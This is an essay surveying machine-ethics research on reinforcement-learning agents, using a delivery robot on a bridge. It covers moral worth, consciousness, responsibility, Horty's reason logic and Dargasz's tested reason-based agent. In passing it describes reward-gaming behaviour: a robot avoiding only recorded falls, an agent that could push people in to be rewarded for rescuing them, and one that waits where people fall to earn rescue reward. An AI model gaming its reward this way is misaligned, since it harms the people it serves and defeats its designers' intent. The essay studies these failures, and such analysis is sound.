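A robot that avoids falls and a robot that avoids recorded falls behave the same way whenever the camera works. Immanuel Kant discussed the human version of this problem in 1785, using the example of a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price, even a child who could easily be overcharged, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper does the right thing but his action has no moral worth. His honesty depends on its being profitable, so it is partly an accident that he treats the child fairly.

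Knoks and Slavkovik describe a similar case. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying has responded to the situation correctly, unlike someone who makes the same donation to look good or because most doctors have brown eyes.

Trained agents can do the right thing even more obviously by accident. For example, a selfish language model cooperated only because Tennant and colleagues had swapped the action labels.

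A good way to test whether the robot is like the shopkeeper is to leave its training as it is and break the connection between falls and reward, as the lorry does. If the robot crosses when the lorry is there, it resembles the shopkeeper. If it waits, engineers still have to check that it is responding to people and not to something that usually goes with them, such as bright clothing. Removing the penalty for falls and retraining the robot is a worse test. The robot would then cross, but only after retraining had changed what it values. A kind person might also start pushing people off bridges if a brain injury destroyed their concern for others, and this wouldn't show that their earlier kindness was selfish.

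Passing these tests wouldn't satisfy Kant, who thought that an action has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right. Other philosophers, including Nomy Arpaly, think it is enough to respond to the features that make the action right, even if the person never thinks of it as right. It is unclear whether a robot that avoids falls because they injure people meets this weaker standard. Its value for "person in the water" works in the same way as a value for "parcel in the water", and nothing so far shows that an injury matters to the robot in a different way from a lost parcel.

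### Whether moral agency needs consciousness

Some philosophers think the robot can't act for ethical reasons because it isn't conscious. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) summarises several arguments of this kind before rejecting them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that making moral judgments requires phenomenal quality, which means that there must be something it feels like to make them. Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that they can't be autonomous or respond to reasons because they can't feel. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences.

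If Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are right, the robot makes no moral judgment when it compares the values of crossing and waiting, however accurately it estimates the danger. But people often make moral choices without noticeable feeling. A driver who stops for a pedestrian may be thinking about dinner. A defender of their view could reply that the driver's habit formed on occasions when the danger to other people did feel serious, and that the robot has never had such an occasion.

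Véliz's claim depends on what "responding to reasons" means. With a penalty of 100 per fall, the robot waits when the risk is 5% and crosses when it is 0.5%, so its behaviour responds to the danger. Véliz must therefore mean more than this, perhaps that the agent appreciates why the danger matters. One can reasonably doubt that an agent could appreciate this if nothing had ever gone well or badly for it.

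Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly something that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. She argues that this requires four abilities: acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and moral understanding. None of these, in her view, depends on phenomenal consciousness. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which only means that information in one part of its mind is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning.

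In her argument about action, she considers the mental states that philosophers usually think lie behind it. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take a passport to Zurich because of that belief, without the belief feeling like anything. The main theories of belief define it by internal representations, patterns of behaviour, or causal roles, not by feeling. Someone can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing. Theories that define desire as pleasure face the problem that pleasure seems to come from satisfying a desire, so it can't be the desire itself. Intentions can also guide an action without feeling like anything in particular.

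A sceptic could reply that these examples show only that conscious beings have some beliefs and desires that don't feel like anything, not that a being with no experiences at all could have beliefs and desires. But the sceptic would then have to explain how consciousness elsewhere in the mind turns an unfelt state into a belief, and the standard theories of belief don't explain this.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) names several recent writers who defend positions related to Semler's, including Simonelli, whose account of understanding would allow a system to grasp concepts without being able to feel. On List's account, AI systems may have intentional states and agency.

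None of this makes the delivery robot a moral agent. Semler sets demanding conditions for having moral concepts. An agent should be able to recombine its concepts, so if it can think that a robot endangers a pedestrian, it should also be able to think that a pedestrian endangers a robot. It should also be able to distinguish moral rules from conventions. The delivery robot loses points both for knocking someone into the river and for driving on the wrong side of the towpath, and it distinguishes the two only by the number of points lost. Semler can therefore agree with the sceptics that this robot doesn't act morally, but for her the reason is that it lacks moral concepts, which a more sophisticated robot could acquire without acquiring feelings.

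### Seeing what matters

Graff's worry about moral competence also doesn't depend on consciousness. His dissertation asks whether AI systems could at least be "functionally moral", meaning that they respond to the morally important features of a situation whether or not they have moral reasons. He argues that we can't trust them to do this across a wide range of situations, because they lack an uncodified skill of recognising those features.

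Suppose the person on the bridge is scattering a relative's ashes. Most people would see at once that they should keep their distance, though hardly anyone has learned a rule about ashes on bridges. They would also see that they needn't keep their distance from someone emptying a dustpan. A robot whose state records only where people are standing would treat the two cases the same way.

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, argues that people learn appropriately from moral examples because they share a form of life. A network can learn from examples without anyone writing down a rule, which might seem to favour deep RL. But from the example of the ashes, it could learn to keep its distance from people in dark clothes, people holding containers, or people who are crying. A child who has been to a funeral is much more likely to pick out the feature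 that matters.

Language models weaken this argument somewhat. They train on a vast amount of writing by people who share a form of life, and many models would probably recognise a funeral from a description. But Graff's claim is about whether we can trust a system across many situations, and the models' answers to moral questions can change when someone relabels the options.

Graff also allows for functionally moral systems in restricted domains of public morality, where this kind of sensitivity matters less. Avoiding collisions on a bridge seems to be such a domain, unlike deciding whether someone standing silently at the railing needs help or wants to be left alone.

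### Responsibility

Even if an agent could act for a moral reason, it might not deserve praise or blame. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that no RL agent can be truly responsible for what it does.

Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. The agent can get grapes by accident, or by mistaking which action leads to them, but if its values are accurate and it makes no errors, it will always choose the cheese. It also can't learn to prefer grapes, because learning means getting better at whatever the reward function specifies. Similarly, an agent whose reward function favours bad conduct over good can't knowingly and competently do good, and it can't reform itself by learning. Sripada concludes that blaming it would be inappropriate.

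He considers several ways to rescue the agent's responsibility:

- Putting it in a larger and more complicated world doesn't change what its reward function favours.
- Adding randomness only makes it less predictable.
- A higher-order reward function could select the first one, but someone would have to specify that higher-order function in advance.
- The designer could tell the agent to do whatever morality requires and let it reason about what that is. Another designer could equally tell an agent to do whatever its selfish interests require, and no moral conclusion it reached would then motivate it.

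A further reply compares the agent to someone who forms beliefs by Bayes' rule, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. With enough evidence, such a person can reach the truth from almost any starting opinion. An agent might similarly reach the right aims from any reward function. Sripada objects that the Bayesian's changing opinions correspond to the agent's learned values, not its reward function. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which Bayesian learning is judged, and that standard doesn't change.

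Unlike some arguments against responsibility, this one doesn't assume that the laws of nature determine everything we do. It also doesn't require people to be responsible for their preferences before they can be responsible for their actions. But it applies to people if they are RL agents too, and Sripada calls whether they are an open empirical question. He accepts that people acquire new attachments, as when someone comes to love a football team after watching it with their father. But he holds that an innate basis for attachment, which the person didn't choose, makes this possible.

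I don't think being unable to choose otherwise is enough to remove responsibility. Some people are so decent that they couldn't knowingly push a stranger into a river for money, and they are no less praiseworthy for it. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* cites two philosophical accounts that use other criteria. Frankfurt emphasises whether people can reflect on their own motives, while Fischer and Ravizza ask whether they can recognise and respond to reasons that bear on their actions. A robot whose reward doesn't take falls into account can't respond to the danger at all, so Fischer and Ravizza could also excuse it. A robot that predicts the fall but gives it too little weight is a harder case, because it looks more like a careless person.

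Turner's point also affects Sripada's argument, which assumes that the agent's aims are the ones in its reward function. A deep network may have learned different aims during training. The reward would then determine less of what the agent can knowingly choose, but the agent wouldn't have chosen these accidental aims either. Treating reward as evidence, as de Font-Reaulx does, would let an agent revise its view of what is valuable. But the target it estimates would still never change, so Sripada could raise the same objection.

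Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that a praiseworthy agent must follow moral rules because it endorses them, not because it fears punishment or because its program leaves it no alternative. It must therefore be able to examine the rules and decide against them. He warns that a machine with this ability might stop endorsing moral rules, since they are often incomplete and inconsistent. It seems better to build a delivery robot without this ability, because the people on the bridge need it to be reliable and can hold the company responsible if something goes wrong.

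### Fitting moral concepts to an RL system

A designer could set aside the robot's inner life and ask which parts of it moral words can describe. Knoks and Slavkovik do this with ideas from metanormative theory, which studies concepts that ethics shares with law, self-interest and other sources of standards. They concentrate on four groups of concepts:

- Deontic concepts, such as right, wrong, required and permissible. They don't come in degrees.
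- Evaluative concepts, such as good, bad and better. They do come in degrees, and something can be neither good nor bad.
- Fittingness concepts, such as appropriate and justified, which apply to how an agent responds to a situation.
- Reason concepts, such as being a reason for or against an action. Reasons have different strengths, and several can bear on the same action.

They also distinguish overall verdicts from the considerations that contribute to them. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner but passes a drowning child on the way. Saving the child is right overall because the child's danger outweighs the promise. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which explains why the rescuer owes the friend an apology.

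To apply these concepts to RL, Knoks and Slavkovik first treat the reward as the agent's self-interest. The table shows which concepts they think fit each part of the system.

| Part of the system | Deontic | Evaluative | Fittingness | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a given state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward signal | No | Yes | No | Yes |

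An action can be good for the agent locally, because it earns an immediate positive reward, or globally, because it belongs to the best policy. Waiting at the bridge is locally bad because it loses 4 points. But if the penalty for a fall is 100, waiting is part of the best policy, so it is the right and fitting choice by the standard of the robot's self-interest. Rewards come in degrees, so they can represent an amount of goodness or the strength of a reason, but not rightness, which doesn't come in degrees.

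What serves an agent's interests may be morally wrong, so Knoks and Slavkovik think that morality needs its own reward function. An action is then morally right if it belongs to the policy that does best on the moral reward. Without such a function, they see no basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral.

They find two problems with treating a reward as a reason. The first is that there are often several reasons for and against an action, but the action receives only one number in a given state. This matters less when the action can have several results with different rewards. The more serious problem is that reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and we shouldn't expect them to be numbers that can always be added up. The same problem arises if the number stands for goodness. Going for a run is good for your health and bad for your comfort, but a single score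 doesn't show both.

A defender of reward could reply that this puts the reason in the wrong place. The reason not to cross is that someone may fall, and the negative number only represents how much that counts. Suppose the reward function subtracts 100 for a fall and 50 for a broken promise. Each term then represents a separate reason, and the total represents the overall verdict. This answers the first problem if the designer keeps the terms separate, since an agent that trains only on the total may not represent them at all. It only partly answers the second. A reward function can combine reasons in complicated ways, such as ignoring a promise once the other person has released the robot from it, but it still has to express every kind of reason on one scale. A utilitarian would accept that, but someone who thinks a broken promise and a broken leg have no common measure would object.

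### Three systems judged by these concepts

Knoks and Slavkovik use their analysis to assess three proposed systems. They credit Abel, MacGlashan and Littman with including a "true ethical utility function", which gives moral words something to refer to. But they object that asking before acting is only one of the morally optimal policies, and that it is moral only incidentally, because the agent follows it to maximise expected reward. They also note that the agent has no aim besides acting morally, whereas most useful machines have a job to do.

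The charge that the agent is only incidentally moral seems too harsh. In Cake or Death, the reward is the moral value of the act, so maximising expected reward is the same as maximising expected moral value. A conscientious person who doesn't know what is right can't do much better than ask someone who does. The objection that the example makes killing right in one state is stronger, because defining reward as moral value doesn't ensure that the designer has assigned the correct values.

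The Pac-Man system by Noothigattu and colleagues, by contrast, has the advantage of giving the agent a goal besides acting morally. But the weights learned from ghost-sparing play mix the game's aims, such as eating dots and winning, with the penalty for eating ghosts. Because there is no separate moral reward, Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling either of the agent's policies moral.

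Subtracting the weights learned from ordinary play wouldn't clearly isolate the moral part. The weight for winning also differed between the two kinds of play, although the moral rule didn't concern winning. Inverse RL doesn't fix the scale of the weights it finds either, so the difference between the two sets has no clear meaning. The criticism therefore seems right for this system.

Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues because its separate reward functions can represent different moral reasons. They object to its fixed ranking of these reasons, since which one matters more can depend on the situation. A drowning child's life outweighs a promise to have dinner, but in another situation the promise might outweigh a small benefit to the child. They also object to counting achievement as a moral value. This objection would no longer apply if achievement always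 ranked last, because the agent would then consider its task only when choosing among the morally best policies.

A defender could let the order depend on the state, so that promises come first in some situations and welfare in others. Someone would then have to specify in advance which features of a situation reverse the order, which is close to the skill that Graff thinks nobody can write down.

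The analysis by Knoks and Slavkovik also leaves out part of what they mean by a fitting response. In their example, two people make the same donation, but only the one who gives because people are dying responds fittingly. Yet in an RL system they call a choice fitting if it belongs to the best policy, and a policy only maps situations to actions. One robot might brake for people and another for bright clothing. If everyone who crosses the bridge wears bright clothing, the two robots make the same choices there, and those choices count as equally fitting. To tell the robots apart, engineers would have to test them on people in dark coats, examine what happens inside their networks, or build robots that store their reasons in a form people can read.

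## Building agents that represent moral reasons explicitly

If a robot stored its reasons in a readable form, engineers could look up why it took an action such as waiting. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed such an RL agent in *Acting for the Right Reasons* but did not test it. Dargasz then built one for her 2025 master's thesis at Saarland University and tested it in small simulated worlds.

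They start from the premise that people who disagree about moral theory can still give each other reasons. Someone who sees a person drowning can recognise a reason to help without first choosing between Kant and utilitarianism. Dargasz argues that putting ethics into a reward commits designers to judging acts by their consequences, and that writing fixed rules commits them to duty-based ethics. She hopes an agent that learns reasons from people can avoid both commitments.

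### Horty's logic of reasons

The design uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty. He treats a reason as the "if" part of a default rule, which is a rule whose conclusion holds unless something overrides it. The bridge needs two:

- Rescue rule: if someone is drowning, rescue them.
- Bridge rule: if someone is on the bridge, don't push them off.

If the robot can obey both rules, it has both duties. If it can't, the logic looks for a set of rules that an ideal reasoner could accept together. Relative to such a set, a rule is binding if it passes three tests:

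- It is triggered, meaning that the facts, together with the conclusions of the accepted rules, make its "if" part true.
- It is not conflicted, meaning that the facts and those conclusions don't contradict its own conclusion.
- It is not defeated, meaning that no triggered rule of higher priority contradicts it.

A set of rules is acceptable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. The table applies this definition to a robot that can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone off the bridge.

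| Rules accepted | Acceptable with no priority | Acceptable if rescue ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| Bridge rule only | Yes | No |
| Rescue rule only | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

A set with neither rule is unacceptable because the rescue rule would then be binding but missing from it, and a set with both would contain a contradiction. If neither rule has priority, the two sets containing just one rule are both acceptable. The robot therefore ought to follow one rule or the other, and Baum and colleagues have it choose at random. Dargasz explains that this keeps the robot from getting stuck like Buridan's ass, the hypothetical donkey that starves between two equally tempting piles of hay.

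Once the rescue rule ranks higher, it defeats the bridge rule, and only one acceptable set remains. The bridge rule stays in the robot's memory and binds again whenever the robot can carry out the rescue without pushing anyone.

### From facts to movements

The agent starts from a list of morally relevant facts, such as "someone is drowning". The simulation supplies these facts, and they are always correct. A real robot would have to establish them itself, for example by telling a drowning person from a swimmer, before it could use this logic.

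A reasoning unit combines the facts with the rules and checks which duties conflict. For each duty, it needs the set of actions that would be a first step towards fulfilling it. Two duties conflict if no action is a first step towards both. Baum and colleagues assumed that someone would provide these sets for every situation. Dargasz derived them from trained neural networks, using a different method for each kind of duty.

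To enforce the prohibition on pushing, one network estimates how likely each action is to knock somebody into the water. A shield blocks any action with an estimate above 0.8, and a delivery network chooses among the rest. For the duty to rescue, Dargasz used RL to train another network to pull people out of the water quickly. This network takes over from the delivery network when the rescue rule is binding. The agent can therefore act on duties to help, which a shield alone handles badly.

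The rescue network always recommends one action, and the reasoning unit counts only that action as rescuing. If the network recommends driving onto the bridge, waiting one step for the bridge to clear counts as a failure to rescue, even if there is plenty of time.

### Learning from a correction

The agent starts with no moral rules. It learns them from a "moral judge", which could be a person or a group. When the agent does something wrong, the judge names the duty the agent should have fulfilled and the fact that was the reason for that duty.

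Suppose the robot has learned both rules but no priority between them. It is at the north end of the bridge, someone is standing directly in front of it, and someone else is drowning further south. The correction then works as follows:

1. The rescue network recommends moving south. The shield for the bridge rule allows every action except moving south, so the duties conflict.
2. Both single-rule sets are acceptable. The robot picks one at random and gets the bridge rule.
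3. The shield blocks the move south, and the delivery network moves the robot left instead.
4. The judge returns the pair "someone is drowning, rescue them".
5. The robot checks whether it already has that rule. It does, so it adds nothing. If the rule were new, it would add it here.
6. It ranks the rescue rule above every rule it had accepted in step 2, which here means the bridge rule.

From then on, the robot attempts the rescue whenever the two duties conflict. It needs only one correction to learn this, whereas an ordinary RL agent might need thousands of penalties. But the judge saw only one person on one bridge, and the robot will apply the priority to every later conflict between the two duties.

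Contradictory corrections cause a worse problem. If a second judge later says the robot should have stayed off the bridge, the robot keeps its earlier ranking and also ranks the bridge rule above the rescue rule. Each rule then defeats the other, so the logic gives the robot no duty in the case the judges disagreed about. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

### Tests in a simulated world

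Dargasz tested the agent on a 7-by-7 grid. Her moral judge, a program with hand-written rules, taught the agent to put rescue first. In the main test, a collision on the bridge always pushed the person into the water. Anyone in the water drowned after a fixed time, which the agent couldn't observe.

Dargasz compared it with an agent trained by the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which combines task and ethics in one reward and calculates the minimum weight ethics must have. That minimum was 3.56 for the whole environment, though she reports training with 3.45. The table shows the results of 1,000 test runs for each agent.

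| | Reason-based agent | Multi-objective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which someone was in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

Both agents rescued everyone who needed it. The reason-based agent detected a conflict between its duties in 44 runs and pushed 44 people, following what the judge had taught it. The multi-objective agent harmed nobody because it had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where a walker on the shore would fall in, and went there to wait. The reason-based agent often finished its delivery before the fall, so fewer of its runs included a rescue.

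Dargasz argues that the multi-objective agent had overfitted, meaning it had learned details of one simulation that wouldn't hold elsewhere. In a real river, nobody knows exactly how long a swimmer has left. The warning is fair, but it doesn't make the 44 pushes necessary. The reason-based agent would push someone even if it had an hour to spare, because it doesn't reason about time.

Dargasz also tested the reason-based agent with random outcomes. A collision now pushed the person off half the time, and a person in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step. She started all 1,000 runs from the dilemma.

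| Chance of drowning per step | People pushed off | Successful rescues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
| 11% | 458 | 719 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 |

The agent made the same choice at every level of risk. Dargasz counts this as a strength, because a change from 10% to 11% shouldn't reverse a moral decision. She concedes that people may object more at 30%, when most rescues fail.

By a rough calculation, waiting one step would multiply the chance of a successful rescue by 0.9 at the lowest risk. If that wait cleared the bridge, there would be about 76 fewer rescues and 456 fewer people pushed. At 30% risk, there would be about 124 fewer rescues and 450 fewer people pushed. People could reasonably disagree about whether either trade-off is worthwhile, but the agent can't weigh either one.

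These random tests left out the multi-objective agent because the method for calculating its weight works only when each action has one possible result. Dargasz suggests using a different multi-objective method for the comparison. Until someone runs that comparison, her claim that explicit reasons transfer better to uncertain settings rests mainly on argument.

### When the bridge changes

Dargasz also changed the environment after training. In one test, people fell in from a bridge instead of from the shore. In another, which had two bridges, a person who had always stood on the left bridge now stood on the right one. The table shows how the agents performed before any retraining.

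| Change | Reason-based agent | Multi-objective agent |
|---|---|---|
| People fall in at a new place | 99 rescues in 396 runs with a fall | 61 rescues in 791 runs with a fall |
| Person stands on the other bridge | 1,000 deliveries, 438 people pushed | 477 deliveries, 195 people pushed |

Both agents did badly. The reason-based agent was easier to repair after the first change because Dargasz only had to retrain its rescue network. For the multi-objective agent, she had to recalculate the ethical weight and train a new agent from scratch.

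The second change was harder to fix. A new network for detecting dangerous actions stopped the pushing, but the delivery network still steered the agent toward the blocked bridge, and only 586 of 1,000 parcels arrived. After Dargasz retrained the delivery network too, the agent delivered every parcel and pushed nobody. A similar failure had occurred earlier, when she trained the delivery network without the shield and then switched the shield on. The agent repeatedly tried to enter the blocked bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 runs.

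The 438 pushes are the most revealing result in the thesis. A duty to rescue cannot excuse them, because the agent detected no conflict. They happened because the network meant to recognise dangerous actions had never learned to account for a person standing in that spot, so an engineer who read the agent's rules would have found nothing wrong with the rules.

The trained networks can also learn a different version of a duty from the one the judge applies. By the judge's standard, the robot should have stayed off an occupied bridge, but it learned only to avoid collisions, so it drove up close behind people. It also rescued whoever was nearest, although the judge's rule was to rescue whoever had fallen in first. Dargasz rewarded the rescue network only when nobody was left in the water, because a reward for each rescue would probably have taught it to push people in and pull them out again.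 Designers who write down the reasons still have to specify a reward, though they can do so for one duty at a time.

On a larger 9-by-9 grid, with three bridges and four people walking about, the reason-based agent delivered every parcel. It made 568 rescues in 577 runs with someone in the water, and pushed 40 people in 40 conflicts. The calculation of the ethical weight for the other agent didn't finish within two hours. Dargasz concludes that that method doesn't scale even to a moderately larger world.

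### Reasons with numerical weights

A fixed priority also doesn't account for the number of people affected. The fact "someone is on the bridge" is the same whether one person is there or ten, so a robot that ranks rescue first would push all ten to reach one swimmer.

In his dissertation, Graff develops an alternative called numeric default logic. Like Horty, he treats reasons as the "if" parts of default rules, but he gives numerical values to both the facts and the rules, so several reasons can add up. The numbers can also represent higher-order reasons, which affect how much other reasons count. For example, if a swimmer is waving cheerfully, the robot has a reason to give less weight to the fact that the swimmer is in deep water.

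A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the rescue rule has a weight of 5, and each person on the bridge triggers a separate rule with a weight of 3. With one person on the bridge, the robot crosses, because 5 is more than 3. With two people, it waits, because the two rules they trigger have a combined weight of 6.

Graff also sketches how an agent could learn the weights of the rules. His logic resembles a neural network, so he proposes training it like one, by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a judge says the robot should have crossed in the case with two people, and each correction changes every weight involved by 0.1. The first correction raises the rescue rule to 5.1 and lowers the other two to 2.9 each. The robot still waits, because the other two rules total 5.8. It crosses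 only after the fourth correction, when the rescue rule outweighs them by 5.4 to 5.2.

Learning is therefore slower than in the design by Baum and colleagues, but one odd judgment does less damage, and contradictory judgments move the weights towards a compromise instead of cancelling both duties. The drawback is that this design, like harm weights, trades off harms on a single scale. Someone who thinks that no number of broken promises can be as bad as a death would prefer Horty's priorities. Graff's weights would at least be attached to named reasons, so people could read them and argue about them.

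Dargasz suggests two ways to make her agent sensitive to outcomes without giving up priorities. One uses the second version of Horty's logic, in which rules can set the priorities of other rules. Under one such rule, avoiding a push could come first if the robot can probably wait and still save the swimmer. Someone would have to decide what "probably" means, but the threshold would be visible in the rule. The other way is to split the duty to rescue in two. The robot's first priority would be saving people before they drown, its second not pushing anyone, and its third getting people out quickly. It would then wait for the bridge to clear if it had time and hurry otherwise.

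### Whether such agents are more justifiable

Dargasz claims that her agent's actions are morally justifiable if its reasoning is sound and its behaviour follows that reasoning. She says the design guarantees the second condition, but the 438 pushes are evidence against this. The design guarantees only that the agent follows its networks' estimates of what the duty requires.

The first condition depends on the judge. Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the agent's own reasons support it, and externally justified if the reasons that really exist support it. Their architecture aims at internal justification. But a judge could have taught the robot to put the bridge rule first, and its choices would have been just as well justified internally. Internal justification therefore can't show which priority is right.

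Dargasz accepts that her claim needs an account of what makes a reason good and of who may act as judge. She considers appointing judges by vote or public deliberation, involving ethicists, and starting the agent with rules that most moral theories support. She also warns that relying on public opinion could mean assuming that whatever people approve of is right.

A better argument for these agents is that people can challenge them. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that people may be satisfied when someone who gives them a vegan lunch says only that it seemed right, but would be less willing to accept that answer from a machine. A critic of Dargasz's agent can look up the priority, object that the robot shouldn't push someone when it has time to wait, and know which line to change. To make the same change in an ordinary deep RL agent, an engineer would have to adjust the reward and retrain the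 agent, without being sure that it would work.

*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that explaining a decision by reasons assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models don't meet this condition, so describing their outputs in terms of reasons may lead users to rely on them too much. The objection only partly applies to Dargasz's agent, because "someone is drowning, and rescue ranks first" correctly describes why the rescue network took control, but not why that network then turned left. A user who hears a good reason for the rescue may wrongly assume there is an equally good reason for the route.

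Following a stored reason is also different from caring about it. Mao and colleagues test an agent's motives by increasing what it must give up to help. They note that an agent might keep helping only because it is inflexible, so researchers must repeat the test with behaviour that has no moral importance. They hadn't yet done this, so they draw no conclusion about the moral cognition of their own agents.

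Dargasz's agent would probably pass both parts. It abandons its delivery to rescue a drowning person, however much the parcel is worth, and it continues delivering when nobody is drowning. But it would pass because a rule switches control from one network to another, and the same mechanism could make it abandon its delivery to rescue a hat.

The reason-based agent's behaviour before a fall is more revealing. Someone who cared about the walkers and had watched them fall in at the same spot day after day would warn them or put up a fence, but this agent drives past because it has no reason to do anything else until someone is in the water. The multi-objective agent goes to the spot and waits for a fall, which earns it the reward for a rescue.
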